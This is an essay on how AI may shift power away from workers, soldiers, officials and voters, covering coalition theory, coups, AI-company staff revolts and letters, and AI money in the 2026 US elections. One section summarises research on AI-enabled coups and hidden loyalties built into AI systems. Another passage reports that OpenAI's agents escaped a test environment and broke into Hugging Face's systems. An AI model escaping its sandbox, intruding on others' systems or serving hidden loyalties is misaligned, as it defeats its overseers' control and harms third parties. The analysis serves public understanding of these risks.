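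Evidence from other countries is also divided. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. But HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that in Canada, youth hiring rates fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to it. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the vulnerable jobs.

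So far, AI has not taken away most workers' ability to strike. Employers who hire fewer beginners may even depend more on their experienced staff for a while. But beginners learn from the routine tasks that AI now does, and if fewer enter an occupation, there will be fewer experienced workers to bargain later.

Governments still rely heavily on people too. Drago and Laine report that taxes on corporate profits made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Most of the rest came from people's earnings and spending. The share from wages is hard to isolate because income taxes also fall on dividends, and people spend both wages and dividends. If other taxes stayed the same, corporate tax receipts would have to more than triple to reach the 30% of revenue that Norway gets from oil, and grow 23-fold to reach Saudi Arabia's 75%.

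### Comparative advantage, customers and votes

Even if AI becomes better than people at every job, people might still have work because of comparative advantage. Suppose a chip can either earn its owner $100 an hour from research or do the work of two bookkeepers. Replacing one bookkeeper for an hour would take half an hour of chip time and cost $50 in lost research income. If the books have to be kept, the owner does better by hiring a person at any wage below $50 an hour.

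This protects jobs but not wages or leverage. If chips became so plentiful that an hour of chip time earned only 2, the owner would pay a bookkeeper no more than 1 an hour. The owner could also break a bookkeepers' strike cheaply, by replacing each hour of their work for 1. The power workers keep therefore depends partly on how scarce compute remains. The enormous sums AI companies now pay for compute suggest it is still very scarce.

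Owners also need customers, and Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy. But this gives an individual company little reason to keep its workers, because it saves the whole wage when it replaces someone and sells mostly to people employed by other companies. Drago and Laine add that the rich could trade land, energy, compute and robots among themselves and spend the proceeds on their own projects, such as colonising Mars. If owners did need mass consumption, they might support cash payments to everyone, but those payments would not give customers a say in how companies use AI.

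The vote is a stronger defence, because people who lose their jobs keep it. An unemployed majority can pass a tax on AI profits as easily as an employed one, although it may have trouble collecting from owners who can leave. Research on oil supports this view, since established democracies have generally survived even when much of the government's money came from oil instead of taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state would lose less by taking away people's rights once it no longer needed their taxes or work. Leaders would then be more tempted to try, but a leader who wants to cancel an election or ignore its result still needs officials to cooperate and police to deal with the protests.

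## The soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation control requires

Company leaders, like political leaders, depend on other people's cooperation. If a chief executive wants to train a model that worries the company's own researchers, some of those researchers still have to run the training. The people who carry out such orders are far fewer than a country's voters or workers, but each can do more by refusing. Whether their refusal protects anyone else depends on how many of them the leader needs and what the leader can offer them.

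### Ten supporters or ten thousand

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow base a theory of government on the number of people a ruler needs. Their "selectorate" is everyone with some say in who rules, and their "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is all voters and the winning coalition is roughly half of them. In a one-party state, millions of party members may belong to the selectorate while the ruler depends on a few dozen generals and party officials.

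Rulers can reward supporters with private favours, such as money and contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water, which also benefit everyone else. Suppose a ruler has a budget of $10 million a year and a selectorate of 100,000 people. The whole budget would pay for clean water worth $2,000 a year to each of them. A rival for power would have the same budget.

Suppose a ruler needs only ten supporters, and a rival promises ten people $1 million each. Once in power, the rival could choose any ten people from a population of 100,000, so a current supporter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen and the promise is worth $100 to them. A promise of clean water that is worth $2,000 to each person keeps its full value, because a supporter would get the water whoever the rival chose. The ruler can beat that offer by paying each of the ten slightly more than $2,000 in cash.

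With 10,000 supporters, the rival's best offer is still clean water, but the ruler would need twice the budget to beat it with cash. The ruler therefore has to provide the water, and the other 90,000 people get it too.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash needed to outbid clean water | What the ruler can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $9.98 million |
| 1,000 | $2 million | $8 million |
| 5,000 | $10 million | Nothing |
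| 10,000 | $20 million | Nothing, and the ruler must provide the water |

In the book's full model, challengers also reward the people who help them seize power, and most leaders supply a mix of favours and public goods. But the simpler example shows why a ruler who needs few people, and can easily replace them, has little reason to serve anyone else.

The evidence is weaker than the logic. Nobody can count a winning coalition, so Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated its size with an index of how openly and competitively a country chooses its leaders. Standard democracy scores use much of the same information. To separate the two, Bueno de Mesquita's team removed from the democracy score everything it shared with coalition size and controlled only for the remainder. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that this attributed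 to coalition size any effect the two had in common. When they controlled for democracy directly, many of the original results no longer held.

Morrow and his co-authors replied the same year with new tests that still linked larger coalitions to many public goods. Governments answerable to more people do seem to provide more for them. Whether the size of the coalition explains this is much less certain, since democracies also have free newspapers and independent courts.

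### Armies that needed millions

States have needed more people for war than for almost anything else. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could carry and supply far more soldiers. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made such armies less useful. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, out of a population of 140 million, and now has about 1.3 million out of some 340 million.

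The rich paid higher taxes in the age of mass armies. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mobilising for war led countries to tax large inheritances heavily, but little evidence that extending the vote did. Income taxes followed a similar pattern, with the top American rate rising from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

The wartime case for conscripting wealth was about fairness, so this does not prove that soldiers forced the rich to pay. But an army of machines would weaken both explanations, because its owners would not have to bargain with soldiers and there would be no conscripts whose sacrifice voters could ask the rich to match.

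Soldiers also matter at home, because they can refuse to fire. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. A visible refusal can therefore spread by changing which side others expect to win.

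Refusal can also fail if someone else is willing to obey. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a court later sent him to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. In 1973, when President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it, but the next official in line complied. Still, the country saw Nixon search for a willing official, and the outcry helped end his presidency.

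Surveillance has needed people too. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and perhaps 180,000 informants, together about one in every sixty people. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of their work. Replacing police and informants with machines would make repression easier, because the state would save their wages and no longer risk them changing sides.

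### Fewer people able to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest treatment of that risk. They argue that seizing power has always required many people's help, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove that need. A leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Someone might also build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others trust, or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. The proposed safeguards aim to restore the check that existed when people could refuse to help, for example by designing AI systems that will not help anyone take power illegally and by letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties.

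No such coup has happened, and the argument assumes AI far more capable and reliable than today's. Military robots need mechanics, fuel and spare parts, so a leader would still depend on some people. But the group could be small enough for the leader to choose its members carefully and pay them well.

Hadshar thinks power could become just as concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she says that running Amazon or invading a country requires the cooperation of many people, "and that puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". Billionaires today can't turn money into labour quickly, because people have particular skills and may dislike the work. With AI, they could pay for more copies of an AI worker, as long as they had the compute.

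In her example, the United States still holds elections, and nobody has formally lost any rights. Party insiders use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best state benefits. They get richer and have little to complain about, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

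One objection is that almost everyone would lose power in this scenario, including many members of today's elite, and would try to prevent it. Hadshar replies that people may not notice in time, especially if journalists and judges come to depend on AI to make sense of events. She also accepts that AI could help the majority to organise faster than ever. Her argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, and she says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if current systems never improved.

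Safeguards can also move power from one small group to another. Hadshar points out that checking models for hidden loyalties makes a coup by a company harder, but removes one way for a company to stop a government that misuses the company's systems.

An elite strong enough to restrain a ruler may also use its strength against the public. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire explains why economic reform has often made dictatorships more violent. New business owners and opposition politicians threaten the officers and party officials who keep the ruler in power. If those insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the ruler reassures them by cracking down on the newcomers. Kaire finds this pattern in about half of all autocracies that opened their economies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal.

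Kaire suspects that AI could change the balance between rulers and insiders. In China, Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission overseeing the sector, while the state promotes firms that share his priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who grow rich from AI owe their success to Xi, he can rely on them and worry less about the old elite. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. The article's headline extends the idea to America, but he discusses AI only in China.

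### The revolt that restored a chief executive

AI companies depend on a few thousand engineers and researchers with rare skills, and OpenAI's staff have shown how much power this gives them. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Within five days Altman had returned as chief executive and most of the board had agreed to leave.

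OpenAI's board had sole formal authority to choose the chief executive, but he could return because the staff and Microsoft wanted him. They were therefore part of the winning coalition, and the board found that it could not govern without them. The staff's threat to leave worked because nearly everyone joined it and because Microsoft's offer of jobs meant they would lose little by leaving.

But the employees used this power to defeat the body that was supposed to restrain the company. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to a charitable mission and no obligation to make money for investors. The staff also had a financial interest in the outcome, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Many signers may simply have thought that the board had acted recklessly and explained itself badly. We can't tell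 from the signatures which reason mattered more. The revolt also didn't give employees a vote on the next board.

Google's staff had used similar pressure for a more public purpose. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The staff had no means of making the promise last, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

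### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of several competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint letter published on 28 July. It warns that automated AI research could make systems improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. Its one request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the letter asks for the ability to slow development but leaves open when anyone should use it.

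A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows who had signed by the end of the first day.

| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, signed anonymously. The named signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

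The signers did not threaten to stop work, and their employers largely agreed with them, so this was hardly a revolt. They argued that no company can realistically slow down alone, which makes the government a more sensible target than any single employer. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the need to coordinate. A researcher who privately wants to slow down learns from it that a thousand others do too. A visible refusal has the same effect in a coup.

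By early December the central request remained mostly unmet. The United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Congress had passed no law to pace AI development. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements, including independent evaluators inside companies and a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signer, wants to coordinate a slowdown using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

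Companies did more on their own. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January and assigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to improve later ones, and its head, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators.

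It is hard to credit the letter with these changes. A week before it appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI cites that incident as a reason for expanding its safety work. The letter may still have made it easier for executives to act, since they knew many of their best researchers would approve.

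### Speaking to outsiders

Employees also have power because they know things the public cannot see. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's conclusions or hope that an employee will disclose more.

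Employees who speak out take a risk. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in 2024, current and former staff of the two companies complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Until that year, OpenAI could threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company.

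In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In its full statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

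OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings, so nobody outside the company can tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees. Wang, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that people who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it may not cover a conversation with an independent evaluator.

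### For the public or for their shares

Shares serve as an AI company's private favours to its employees. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, an Anthropic employee who owns 0.001% of the company has shares worth $14 million. A regulation that lowered the share price by 10% would cost that employee $1.4 million, far more than most members of the public would each ever gain from the regulation.

Yet Anthropic's employees supplied nearly half of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, less than four months before their company sold shares to the public. This is some evidence that they care about more than money. Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that one signer, Jacob Coxon, has since pledged to donate his equity. But most of them gave up very little by signing. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its place among the leaders, and it might gain from rules that newer competitors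 found harder to meet.

Researchers can also influence companies when they choose where to work. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible while talented researchers are scarce. It works best for practices that researchers value. It would not lead a company to share its profits with the public or accept a vote on its decisions.

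Staff and the public have the most interests in common on catastrophic risk, because an engineer's family would be in as much danger as anyone else's. They have the least in common on how wealth and control are distributed, because employees belong to the elite that the public would want to constrain.

### When AI does the research

AI companies may soon need fewer engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

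OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI reported these figures itself and may benefit from making its products look powerful. But they suggest that many researchers would already rather lose several colleagues than their agents.

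Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model make even larger claims. They told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR estimates that the company is actually progressing at only about 1.9 times its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

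The difference matters for a repeat of November 2023. Suppose 95% of a company's researchers walked out. If AI made the remaining 5% twelve times as productive, they could do 60% of the work the full staff could do without AI. If it only doubled their productivity, they could do 10%, and the company would be in serious trouble. The lower figure is probably more realistic today. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, cites METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

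Even so, the fewer people a company still needed, the more power each would have. If only forty researchers understood how to train the next model, they could stop the company by leaving together. But they would also be easy to keep, because paying each of them $50 million would cost $2 billion, far less than the $15 billion a year that Anthropic may pay for a single data centre.

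## Divided elites, campaign money and the 2026 American elections

An AI company may be able to keep its researchers by paying them, but it can't use money to make a competitor want the same laws. When members of an elite disagree, each side has a reason to look for allies among the public, who may then gain influence without threatening anyone. Two theories of democratisation start from such disagreements.

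### Elites who wanted more voters

Lizzeri and Persico argue that much of Britain's elite gained from extending the vote. Politicians who needed more supporters had to replace private favours with public goods, as in Bueno de Mesquita's theory of winning coalitions.

A simplified example shows why an elite might prefer to extend the vote. A town has 1,000 residents, of whom 100 can vote, and a budget of 100. It could build a sewer worth 1.5 to each resident, but a candidate can win by offering 51 voters 1.96 each in cash instead. The other 49 voters get nothing, and since no voter knows in advance which group they will be in, each can expect about 1 on average. If all 1,000 residents can vote, the candidate has to split the same money among 501 people, who would get 0.20 each. The sewer then wins, and the original voters get 1.5 instead of an average of 1.

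Lizzeri and Persico point out that sewers and clean water became more valuable as British towns grew and disease spread, and that local governments spent more on them after the reforms. Their account involves no threat of revolt, but it works only if new voters want these services more than the old voters' property, and the old voters could not be sure of that beforehand.

Ansell and Samuels describe a different motive in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). Merchants and industrialists who grew rich under a government of landowners feared that the state would take their wealth. They wanted elections and parliaments for protection and had little interest in equality. The theory predicts that democracy becomes more likely when a new class is getting rich, even though this raises income inequality, and less likely when a few families own the land. Ansell and Samuels find both patterns in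 data going back to the nineteenth century.

Applied to AI, Lizzeri and Persico's theory predicts that a company will support wider public control if its competitors are winning the private favours, such as permits and government contracts, or if it needs something no company can provide alone. One example is protection from a catastrophe that would turn the public against the whole industry. Ansell and Samuels's theory predicts that newer companies will ask for rules that stop the government or older competitors from harming them. It gives those companies no reason to support a wealth tax or a public vote on how they train their models.

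AI companies disagreed openly about regulation in 2026, and neither theory fits the disagreement perfectly. Anthropic asked the state for stricter rules, whereas the rising owners in Ansell and Samuels's theory wanted protection from the state. Anthropic's request looks more like support for a public good, such as a sewer, though a company may also want rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Ansell and Samuels's theory would not predict that offer, though a stake in the fund would not by itself give citizens a vote on what AI companies do.

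### Loud issues and quiet ones

Even a divided industry has far more money than most of the people it affects. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper examines when that matters and concludes that business tends to win on technical issues that few people follow and to lose on visible ones. Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters followed the subject and politicians relied on managers' expertise. They did worse on executive pay once it became a public scandal.

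A better-known study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), suggests that ordinary voters have little influence on policy. It compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with the views of people on median incomes, people near the top of the income scale and interest groups. After accounting for the views of the other two groups, the study found that the views of median earners had almost no effect. Changes that 80% of affluent people supported happened about 45% of the time, compared with 18% for changes that only 20% supported.

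Later researchers disputed how much this proves. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method could miss real influence by average citizens because their views were so close to those of the affluent. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The middle class therefore lost less often than the original result suggests, but it may have won partly because somebody powerful agreed with it.

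The study also averages over issues that get a lot of public attention and issues that get little, and AI policy includes both. Anyone can see a data centre, but few voters have a view on how much computing power should bring a model under a safety law.

The same policy can even attract wide public attention when a politician announces it and little when officials carry it out. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe how Greg Abbott, then governor of Texas, first called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" and later promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres. Texas shut down the automatic system that was still issuing some of these permits only after the advocacy group Public Citizen discovered them. Public anger changed the governor's position within a year, but a specialist group had to check whether the permits had stopped.

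### Two campaign networks

Two networks of super PACs brought the industry's disagreement into the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

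Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News (2026) reports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work makes it easier for the group to raise election money elsewhere.

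NDTV Profit (2026) gives both networks' results a few days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |

Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, counts a smaller total of $79 million from all AI committees across 68 congressional seats, of which $50.2 million benefited Democrats (*A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026). She uses federal filings on House and Senate races, but the networks also spent money on state races and on running their own organisations.

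The industry was divided in other ways too. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California and joined Google in backing another super PAC.

### The race that the bigger spender lost

The two networks fought hardest over one seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI, ran in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Fortune (2026) puts the total on his side at $19 million, including spending by other committees that supported AI safety rules.

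Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

It isn't clear that the money decided the result. An AI safety advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss. But $8 million of attacks can still frighten a legislator elsewhere without a wealthy network to defend them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was not deterred. He refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, criticised AI money during his campaign and won a seat in the state senate.

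The attack also divided Leading the Future's own supporters. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the election loss "a tactical defeat" but a strategic victory, in an article republished by the advocacy group Encode. Carson had an interest in describing it that way, but the employees' objections cost his opponents more than three times what they had spent against Bores.

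### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's win rate is much higher than Public First's, but a committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would also finish with 41 wins out of 48.

The crypto industry's Fairshake network claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Safe races made up 61% of the contests in which crypto and AI committees spent money, but received only 18% of the dollars. Committees spend on safe races to earn the loyalty of people who will be in Congress anyway.

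Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. This is consistent with Culpepper's argument, since fewer people follow a primary than a general election.

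The network's largest spending on a close general election went to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on the race, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the network supported in North Carolina and Montana also lost.

These defeats don't prove that the money had no effect. Graham might have gained two percentage points from it and still lost. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar candidates who did and did not receive help, which is difficult because committees don't choose candidates at random.

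A candidate who wins may also disappoint the donors. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". But donors don't need their candidates to agree with them on everything. Stopping a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, and access to a few well-placed members can be enough to do it.

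### Musk and the national swing

AI committees spent little compared with one AI owner, Elon Musk. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts his spending at more than $445 million, including $205 million in Texas in a failed attempt to elect Ken Paxton to the Senate. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives a total of $446 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports roughly $224 million for Republicans in Texas. The Texas figures may differ because the lower one is for the Senate race and the higher one is for Republicans across the state.

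Musk supported Republicans for many reasons besides AI, and so did other technology investors. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $116 million, more than twice what they gave to Leading the Future, and most of it went to Republicans. Counting only committees with AI in their mission misses most of the political money that AI owners spent.

Nearly all of this money went to Republicans, who had a very bad year. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters in 2026 were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Graham might have lost even if he had never mentioned data centres. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), Republicans lost Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where AI committees had spent very little. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican committee with no special interest in AI, spent over $558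 million and lost its five most expensive races.

The swing also makes it harder to credit Public First for its successes. One of its best results was in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, who helped write the state's AI law, unseated a Republican congressman. Rutinel made that law central to his campaign, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere. Public First also supported several Republicans who lost.

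Exit polls suggest that AI still had some influence. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report that, in NBC polling, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But the economy and corruption ranked higher. Voters may also exaggerate an issue's importance when asked whether it mattered, because saying yes is easier than explaining why they ignored it.

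Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a somewhat better test, a survey of 1,000 adults in August. In it, 65% opposed data centres in their community, including 52% of Republicans. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics, so the link is less likely to be just Democrats disliking data centres. The survey doesn't show whether opposition to data centres came before the plan to vote Democratic. President Trump strongly supported data centres, and people who had lost patience with him may have turned against them for that reason.

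On this evidence, opposition to AI probably helped some Democrats in close races, but it did not cause the national result. Politicians may still draw a stronger conclusion. If members of Congress believe that the AI industry's support is politically dangerous to them, its money will give it less influence, whether or not they are right.

### From votes to laws

Two states have laws specifically for developers of the most advanced models. California's, which Scott Wiener wrote as a state senator, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and notify the state of serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Wiener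 won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's help.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026. Colorado's law concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so it affects companies that use AI at least as much as those that train the largest models.

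These laws help the public learn what companies are doing, but they do little to stop it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws do not require state approval before a model's release. Wiener's earlier bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to submit to audits, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after strong industry opposition.

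Congress could cancel even these limited duties by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which doesn't require a vote in Congress. In August 2026 Trump was still pressing for a federal framework to override "cumbersome" state laws (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

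The question was still open when Americans voted in November. Supporters of pre-emption have until 3 January 2027, when the outgoing Congress ends, to attach it to another bill. After that they will face many new members who campaigned against the industry. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and it also signed the voluntary White House accord. National rules could be stricter than California's, or they could replace state laws with something weaker. Voters will find it hard to tell which, because that may depend on a few clauses about what states can still do.

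The rules of Congress favour those content with current law. A spokesman for Leading the Future told reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Most bills to override state laws need the same 60 votes. The president can also veto a national safety law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. The November results therefore do more to protect the laws of California and New York than to create a federal one. Little changes for companies in states without such laws while Congress is deadlocked.

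Governors and state legislators can act sooner. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These wins and the local votes against data centres give opponents real power over construction, but much less over a model trained in another state. Californians' rejection of Proposition 40 suggests that anger at AI companies does not necessarily lead to support for taxing their owners.

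### Can any law reach AI?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) doubts that better laws would help and argues that neither democratic nor authoritarian governments can restrain AI's growing power. When a company copies music to train a model, a court can decide whether this was legal. Veitch thinks an autonomous system's decisions are different because the system is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court could recognise and doesn't fear punishment. He calls these decisions "a-legal", meaning that the law can't classify them as either legal or illegal.

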